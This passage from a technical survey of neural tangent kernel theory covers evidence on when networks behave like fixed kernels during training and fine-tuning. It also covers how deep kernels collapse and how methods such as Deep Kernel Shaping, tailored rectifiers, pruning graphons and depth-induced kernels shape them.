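The network's curve was steeper than the kernel's at every width from 16 to 1,024 channels. There was some sign of the kernel regime, though, when the training set was fixed at 4,000 examples. Widening the network first improved its accuracy, then lowered it towards that of the infinite kernel. The effect was clearer on a second task, telling odd from even house numbers, with only 1,000 examples and up to 4,096 channels. Vyas and colleagues point out that the theory requires the width to be much larger than the number of examples, whereas in practice it is usually much smaller.

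Reducing the learning rate had a stronger effect. At a thousandth of the base rate, the exponent was between those of the two kernels. *Is deeper better?* (2020) likewise found that the test error approaches the tangent kernel's when the learning rate is small enough. But matching errors don't prove that the kernel stayed fixed. Fort and colleagues found that a network of ordinary width still beat its linear approximation at very low learning rates if they switched to the approximation in the first few epochs. The difference disappeared when they switched later. After those first epochs, slow training behaves like a kernel method, but with a kernel that has already adapted to the data.

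Large learning rates have the opposite effect. When Long trained networks to the same low training loss at different rates, the higher rates generally produced more accurate kernels. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) links such changes to sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction. In gradient descent with large steps, the sharpness can rise until training is barely stable and then repeatedly fall and rise again. In an experiment with 200 training examples, the kernel's alignment with the labels usually jumped while the sharpness fell, and it grew more slowly or declined while the sharpness rose.

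The initial kernel may still be useful for comparing tasks. According to *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021), the kernel's alignment with the target function ranks tasks well by how hard they are for deep networks. The ranking doesn't predict how many examples a network needs.

### A vision transformer

Most of the networks above are small and convolutional. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the tangent kernel of a vision transformer, an image network built from attention layers, for 800 epochs. The kernel's distance from a fixed reference kernel fell sharply during the first 50 epochs and then stayed near zero. Tables of the kernel's values looked almost identical from epoch 219 on.

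This again supports a nearly fixed kernel late in training, but not at the start. The evidence is also limited because it covers only ten training examples, or 55 different kernel values. Small changes that improve the predictions could easily be invisible on this scale.

### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, which are no longer independent Gaussians, so the tangent kernel at those weights is not the one that the skeleton defines. Models with the same architecture but different pretraining will generally have different kernels, and one has to compute each kernel from the model's own gradients. The kernel of a pretrained model already reflects what the model learned in pretraining. Because it doesn't depend on the new task's training labels, the sample-size guarantee applies to it as it does to any fixed kernel.

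Another reason to expect the kernel to stay fixed is that a pretrained model may need only a small adjustment. In the earlier model with a single weight and output $w^2-1$, the kernel doubled as training moved the output from 0 to 1. If the output starts at 0.9 instead, the kernel grows by only 5%.

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this for wide networks, including transformers. They assume that as the width grows, the pretrained model comes to solve the new task before any fine-tuning. To make this assumption plausible, they turn each task into the kind of problem the model saw in pretraining. For example, one can classify a film review by adding "It was" and a blank, then comparing the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

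They tested the idea on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa-base, a transformer pretrained to fill in missing words. The table shows test accuracy in per cent on some of these tasks, with 64 training examples per class and stochastic gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel at the pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 68.9 | 66.5 |
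| The same with three possible answers (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

By their count, the kernel solved 12 of the 14 tasks, meaning that it reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. For 8 tasks, fine-tuning also passed two direct tests of kernel behaviour: the model's linear approximation achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries was below 2. These thresholds are generous, since a kernel whose entries all doubled would pass the second test.

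The prompt made a large difference. When Malladi and colleagues added a new output layer instead of using a prompt, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3. They suspect that the kernel failed on TREC because the prompt was just a colon, which gave the model little information about the task. But the pretrained model's initial accuracy doesn't fully explain how well the kernel does. On SNLI, the model was already much better than chance and the kernel still did poorly, while on RTE the model started near chance and the kernel did well.

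The kernel solved the news task, but fine-tuning with Adam, an adaptive optimiser, didn't show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate that gave the best accuracy, which was too large for the kernel to describe training.

Where the kernel regime holds, it helps explain why LoRA works. In LoRA, the change to each weight matrix is a product of two thin matrices, one initially random and the other initially zero. The gradient for the zero-initialized matrix is a random projection of the full gradient. Random projections approximately preserve inner products if they have enough dimensions, so LoRA has nearly the same tangent kernel as full fine-tuning.

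All these experiments used one fairly small model and at most a few hundred examples per class. For larger language models, theorists sometimes assume less. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies how fine-tuning affects a model's learned behaviour, assumes only that the relative pattern of the kernel's values stays roughly stable. The earlier measurement it cites in support covers only fine-tuning runs of limited length.

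Another way to test linearity is to combine separately fine-tuned models. If fine-tuning were linear in the weights, adding the weight changes from two tasks would also add the changes in the model's output. This "task arithmetic" works in large pretrained models, but Favero concludes that linear fine-tuning isn't the reason. Task arithmetic works better when the models are replaced with their linear approximations, so ordinary fine-tuning must depart from the kernel regime enough to affect the results.

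## Tests by design: using the kernel to build networks

Researchers can test whether a bad kernel causes bad training by changing a network's activations or starting weights so that its kernel takes a chosen form, then seeing whether the network trains better. This is a more direct test than comparing trained networks with kernels, because a comparison can't show cause. Researchers have done this mostly with very deep networks, whose kernels fail in a predictable way.

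### Why deep kernels collapse

The kernel of $m$ fully connected layers with the same normalised activation $\sigma$ is computed by applying the dual activation $\hat\sigma$ $m$ times, starting from the average similarity $\rho$ of the two inputs. Daniely and colleagues prove that, unless $\sigma(z)$ is $z$ or $-z$, the result converges to the same number $\rho^*$ as $m$ grows, for every $\rho$ strictly between $-1$ and 1. A deep enough network therefore gives almost all pairs of inputs the same similarity.

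The proof uses the power series $\hat\sigma(\rho)=\sum_k b_k\rho^k$, whose coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1. The coefficient $b_1$ is less than 1 because $\sigma$ isn't $z$ or $-z$.

1. If $\rho$ is negative, applying $\hat\sigma$ raises it. The terms after $b_0$ add up to at least $-|\rho|(1-b_0)$, so $\hat\sigma(\rho)\ge b_0-|\rho|(1-b_0)\ge\rho$. Equality would require $b_1=1$.
2. Between 0 and 1, $\hat\sigma(\rho)-\rho$ is convex, and it is zero at $\rho=1$. It isn't zero everywhere, so it has at most one other zero. Let $\rho^*$ be that zero, or 1 if there is none. Then $\hat\sigma(\rho)>\rho$ below $\rho^*$, and $\hat\sigma(\rho)<\rho$ between $\rho^*$ and 1.
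3. Because $\hat\sigma$ never decreases on this interval, a value that starts between $\rho^*$ and 1 keeps falling but never drops below $\rho^*$. A value that starts below $\rho^*$ rises, and if it jumps past $\rho^*$ it falls from then on. Either way the sequence has a limit, which $\hat\sigma$ must leave unchanged, and $\rho^*$ is the only such point it can reach.

For perpendicular inputs, the ReLU's dual gives a cosine similarity of 0.318 after one layer, 0.494 after two and 0.605 after three. Martens and colleagues find that 100 layers map every initial similarity from $-1$ to 1 to a value between 0.996 and 1.

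The slope $\hat\sigma'(1)$ determines which kind of limit a network has. A convex curve lies above its tangents, so if the slope is at most 1, the curve stays above the diagonal and $\rho^*=1$. If the slope is greater than 1, the curve crosses the diagonal at some $\rho^*<1$. In the branching process described earlier, $\rho^*$ is the probability that the family dies out, and the slope is the average number of children.

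The ReLU is the borderline case, with a slope of exactly 1. It collapses slowly, with the gap between the similarity and 1 shrinking like $44/m^2$. Martens and colleagues prove that the collapse is exponential for any other slope. With the normalised tanh, for example, $\rho^*=0$ and each layer multiplies a small similarity by about 0.93, so a similarity of 0.5 falls below 0.001 after 100 layers.

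Both kinds of collapse make learning difficult. If $\rho^*=1$, the last hidden layer is almost the same for every input, so the output weights would have to be enormous to separate the inputs. If $\rho^*<1$, the table of kernel values has 1 on the diagonal and about $\rho^*$ everywhere else. A kernel method can then fit any training labels, but its prediction at a new input is $\sum_i c_i\,\kappa(x,x_i)\approx\rho^*\sum_i c_i$, which is the same for all new inputs. Martens and colleagues similarly conclude from the tangent kernel that a collapsed network trains slowly, generalises poorly, or both.

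### The edge of chaos

Signal propagation is a closely related approach inspired by methods from physics. Poole and colleagues (2016) tracked the size of the signal and the correlation between two inputs through a random network, using essentially the same equations as the kernel. Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) used this analysis to initialise deep networks, choosing the variances of the weights and biases so that the correlation map has slope 1 at $\rho=1$. This is the "edge of chaos", the boundary between networks that make nearby inputs merge and networks that drive them apart.

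According to Martens and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues used a version of this method in 2018 to train plain convolutional networks with up to 10,000 layers on CIFAR-10. With standard initialisation, such networks are almost impossible to train even when they are much shallower. Changing the kernel at initialisation can therefore determine whether a network trains.

However, a slope of 1 doesn't guarantee a useful kernel. A ReLU network with the usual weight variance meets the condition, yet its kernel still collapses within 100 layers. For most activations, infinitely many combinations of weight and bias variance meet the condition, and the method doesn't specify which to use.

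### Deep Kernel Shaping

Martens and colleagues' own method, Deep Kernel Shaping, accounts for the network's actual depth. It controls the C map of the whole network, which combines the layers' dual activations. This map gives the similarity of two inputs after the last layer as a function of their initial similarity.

The method relies on a simple bound. Let $C(\rho)=\sum_k b_k\rho^k$ be a C map with $b_0=0$. Then

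$$|C(\rho)-\rho|\ \le\ (1-b_1)+\sum_{k\ge2}b_k\ =\ 2(1-b_1)\ \le\ 2\,(C'(1)-1).$$

The last step holds because $C'(1)-1=\sum_k(k-1)b_k$. The slope at 1 therefore limits how far the map can be from the identity anywhere. Every layer's map sends 1 to itself, so by the chain rule the slopes at 1 of consecutive layers multiply. Martens and colleagues usually aim for an overall slope of 1.5, which for 100 layers means a slope of $1.5^{1/100}\approx1.004$ per layer.

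A slope too close to 1 also causes problems. Suppose we replace the ReLU with $\max(0,z+10^{100})-10^{100}$. For any realistic input this equals $z$, so the kernel doesn't collapse. But the network is effectively linear, and gradient descent would have to change the weights enormously to make it nonlinear. Deep Kernel Shaping therefore gives each layer the largest slope that the overall limit allows.

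To achieve this, it replaces each activation $\sigma(z)$ with

$$\gamma\,\big(\sigma(\alpha z+\beta)+\delta\big)$$

and chooses the four constants to meet four conditions for a standard Gaussian input:

- The output has mean zero, so that $C(0)=0$.
- The output has mean square 1.
- The C map has the required slope at 1.
- A small error in the mean square of the input causes an equally large error in the mean square of the output.

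The first two conditions give formulas for $\delta$ and $\gamma$, and a computer solves the other two for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For tanh and 100 layers, the solution is $\alpha=0.090$, $\beta=-0.56$, $\gamma=14.9$ and $\delta=0.505$. Most values of $z$ are between $-2$ and 2, so the inputs to tanh are mostly between about $-0.74$ and $-0.38$. The curve bends only slightly over this range, and $\gamma$ scales the output back up to a normal size.

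The transformation changes only where training starts and how the weights affect the output. The network can still express the same functions, because the weights and biases of the neighbouring layers could absorb all four constants.

For smooth activations, one can work out the resulting kernel approximately. The four conditions leave an activation that is almost linear, with a small second Hermite component, so a layer's C map is close to $(1-b)\rho+b\rho^2$ with $b\approx0.004$. Each layer then reduces $\rho/(1-\rho)$ by about 0.4%, and 100 layers reduce it by a factor of 1.5. The C map of the whole network is therefore about

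$$C(\rho)=\frac{2\rho}{3-\rho}.$$

The table compares this with two ordinary networks of the same depth.

| Similarity of the inputs | After 100 ReLU layers | After 100 normalised tanh layers | After 100 shaped layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.996 | 0.000 | −0.286 |
| 0 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.857 |

Convolutional networks need two further changes. The method rescales the input so that the signal has the same size at every position. It also starts each filter with non-zero weights only at its centre, which keeps signals at different positions separate and lets a single number describe each similarity.

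In a network with skip connections, the slope limit has to hold for every part. If a skip connection and a branch of $D$ layers contribute equally to the output, and each layer has slope $\psi$, the overall slope is $(1+\psi^D)/2$. The overall slope can look moderate even when the branch's slope, $\psi^D$, is about twice as large.

### Training without skip connections or normalisation

Martens and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with a modified ResNet-101, a residual network with about 100 layers. They removed its skip connections and batch normalisation, which are normally used to make such deep networks trainable. Each run lasted up to 200,000 steps with 512 images per step. An automatic search over 36 parallel runs adjusted the learning rate separately for each method.

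The shaped networks with tanh or softplus (a smooth version of the ReLU) trained as fast as a standard ResNet when the optimiser was K-FAC, which uses an approximation of the loss's curvature. The same network without shaping trained much more slowly or stopped improving early. Martens and colleagues believe this was the first time a network without skip connections or normalisation had matched a ResNet's training speed on ImageNet. However, they measure speed in steps, and a K-FAC step takes more computation than a step of stochastic gradient descent.

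With stochastic gradient descent, the shaped networks beat the unshaped ones but didn't train as fast as a standard ResNet. When Martens and colleagues restored the skip connections, shaped networks with softplus or ReLU activations matched the ResNet's speed, still without normalisation. Shaping also led to much faster training than the edge-of-chaos method, both on ImageNet and in 250-layer networks on CIFAR-10.

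However, the shaped networks' top-1 test accuracy on ImageNet was a few percent below that of standard ResNets. Even with K-FAC, which trained both types equally fast, the shaped networks overfitted more. Martens and colleagues tuned all the networks for training speed and left out the usual penalty on large weights, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate either type could become.

### What the kernel predicted

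The theory predicts that training should fail if the overall slope is too high or too low. At depth 100, slopes of 1.001 and 10,000 made training much slower, while 1.01 and 100 still gave competitive speeds. The theory also suggests that the choice of activation should matter little after shaping. Among twelve activations trained with K-FAC, including some that usually perform badly, only the ReLU, the one activation that can't meet all four conditions, was clearly slower.

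The same calculation helps explain why standard designs that combine layer normalisation with skip connections work. Layer normalisation gives each layer's output mean zero and a fixed size. Placed after a ReLU, it changes the C map to $(C(\rho)-C(0))/(1-C(0))$ and raises the slope from 1 to $\pi/(\pi-1)\approx1.47$. After 50 such layers the slope is about 200 million, and almost all similarities collapse to zero. Skip connections change the kernel by reducing this slope. If each layer is a branch that supplies 5% of the signal's mean square and a skip connection supplies the other 95%, the slope per layer falls to 1.023, and after 50 layers it is only 3.2.

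Other results don't follow from the kernel. The choice of optimiser doesn't change a shaped network's conjugate kernel at initialisation, but without skip connections, K-FAC trained these networks much faster than stochastic gradient descent did. With stochastic gradient descent, the ReLU was no longer slower than the other activations. Minimising the growth of errors in the signal's size should make the kernel approximation more accurate, but with tanh it slowed training compared with keeping the errors constant. Rescaling the input at every position, which the theory requires, seemed to slow training slightly unless the data were badly scaled.

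The shaped kernel is also a poor guide to what the trained network learns. The power series of $2\rho/(3-\rho)$ starts with $\tfrac23\rho+\tfrac29\rho^2$, so two thirds of the kernel's weight is on linear functions. Only the filters' central weights start nonzero, so the initial network combines neighbouring pixels only through pooling. It has to learn any other local patterns, and the features that recognise objects, during training. A well-shaped kernel helps with this by letting gradients carry useful information through 100 layers.

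### Tailored rectifiers and transformers

The ReLU can't meet all four conditions because $\max(0,\alpha z+\beta)=\alpha\max(0,z+\beta/\alpha)$ for positive $\alpha$. The factor $\alpha$ in front has the same effect as changing $\gamma$, which leaves only three useful constants. Zhang, Botev and Martens addressed this in 2022 with tailored rectifiers. These are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a number $s$ instead of setting them to zero, and $s$ is adjusted to the network.

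The dual activation shows why this helps. We can write the leaky ReLU as a multiple of $z$ plus a multiple of $|z|$. One part is odd and the other even, so their cross terms vanish. After normalisation, the dual is

$$\hat\sigma(\rho)=\rho+\frac{(1-s)^2}{1+s^2}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}-\rho\arccos\rho}{\pi}.$$

With $s=0$ this is the ordinary ReLU. A larger $s$ reduces how much each layer adds to the similarity, and with $s=1$ the similarity doesn't change. With $s=0.72$, each layer adds about 5% of what a ReLU layer would. One hundred layers then raise the similarity of perpendicular inputs to about 0.69, close to the 0.68 that four ordinary ReLU layers produce. A designer can therefore increase $s$ to make a network deeper without making its kernel collapse further.

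Deep Kernel Shaping doesn't cover attention layers, because no one-dimensional C map describes them. Later researchers extended the approach to transformers by also modifying the attention layers.

### Kernels of pruned networks

Removing connections can also change the kernel. Pruning at initialisation deletes most of a network's weights before training, which saves memory and computation. Networks with the same number of remaining weights can train at very different speeds, depending on which connections remain. To explain this, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Graphon Limit Hypothesis* that each pruning method produces a characteristic connection pattern as the network gets wider.

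They describe the pattern between two layers with a graphon, a function $W(u,v)$ that gives the probability of a connection between neurons at positions $u$ and $v$. Positions run from 0 to 1 within each layer. The covariance of the pre-activations at position $u$ is then

$$\int_0^1 W(u,v)\,\Sigma(v)\,dv,$$

where $\Sigma(v)$ is the expected product of the outputs at position $v$ in the layer below. A skeleton node averages its incoming kernels with equal weights, whereas here the pruning pattern supplies the weights. Pham and colleagues derive a tangent kernel for such networks, assuming that the patterns do converge.

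Random pruning gives a constant graphon, $W=c$, where $c$ is the fraction of weights that remain. By their formula, this multiplies the tangent kernel of a network with $L$ hidden layers by $c^L$. If 10% of the weights remain in a network with three hidden layers, the kernel is 1,000 times smaller. At the same learning rate, the network trains 1,000 times more slowly, but it learns the same functions in the same order. This exact scaling requires an activation like the ReLU. With tanh, a weaker signal would also change the kernel's shape, unless one enlarges the remaining weights to compensate.

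Other pruning methods favour certain neurons. Pham and colleagues compared random pruning with SNIP, which scores connections by their effect on the loss, and Synflow, which tends to preserve many paths through the network. They removed 50% to 95% of the weights from networks with layers of 1,024 neurons, then trained the pruned networks on MNIST. In the first 200 steps, the loss fell faster with SNIP and Synflow than with random pruning. As they removed more weights with SNIP and Synflow, the largest eigenvalues of the tangent kernel also made up a larger share of the total. These eigenvalues correspond to the components a network learns fastest.

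This agrees with the theory, but three pruning methods on one easy dataset are limited evidence, and fast progress in the first 200 steps doesn't imply a better final network. The patterns also haven't been proved to converge. Pham and colleagues found that they became steadily more similar to those at width 2,000 as the width increased from 100, but 2,000 was the largest width they tested. They haven't yet used the kernel to design a better pruning method.

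### Kernels from growing depth

The kernels so far all come from networks whose width goes to infinity. In *Depth-induced NTK*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2025) let the depth grow instead. Shortcuts in their network run from regularly spaced layers directly to the output, which adds up the signals from those layers. The sum gains terms as the network gets deeper. The terms aren't independent, but layers far apart are only weakly related, so a generalised central limit theorem still gives a Gaussian process.

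Tian and colleagues derive a tangent kernel for this network and prove that it stays fixed during training under certain conditions. They also prove that its smallest eigenvalue grows at least in proportion to the input dimension, so the kernel can't shrink to zero. In experiments, their kernel performed about as well as the usual infinite-width tangent kernel.

The theory assumes that every layer shrinks differences between signals by at least a fixed factor. If that factor is 0.9, the difference between two inputs is at most about 0.5% of its original size after 50 layers. Most of the information about the input then has to reach the output through shortcuts from the early layers. A square layer of ReLUs with ordinary Gaussian weights of variance $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of neurons, violates the assumption because its weight matrix can stretch some differences by a factor of about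 2. Tian and colleagues write that they require a factor below 1 only to simplify some proofs.
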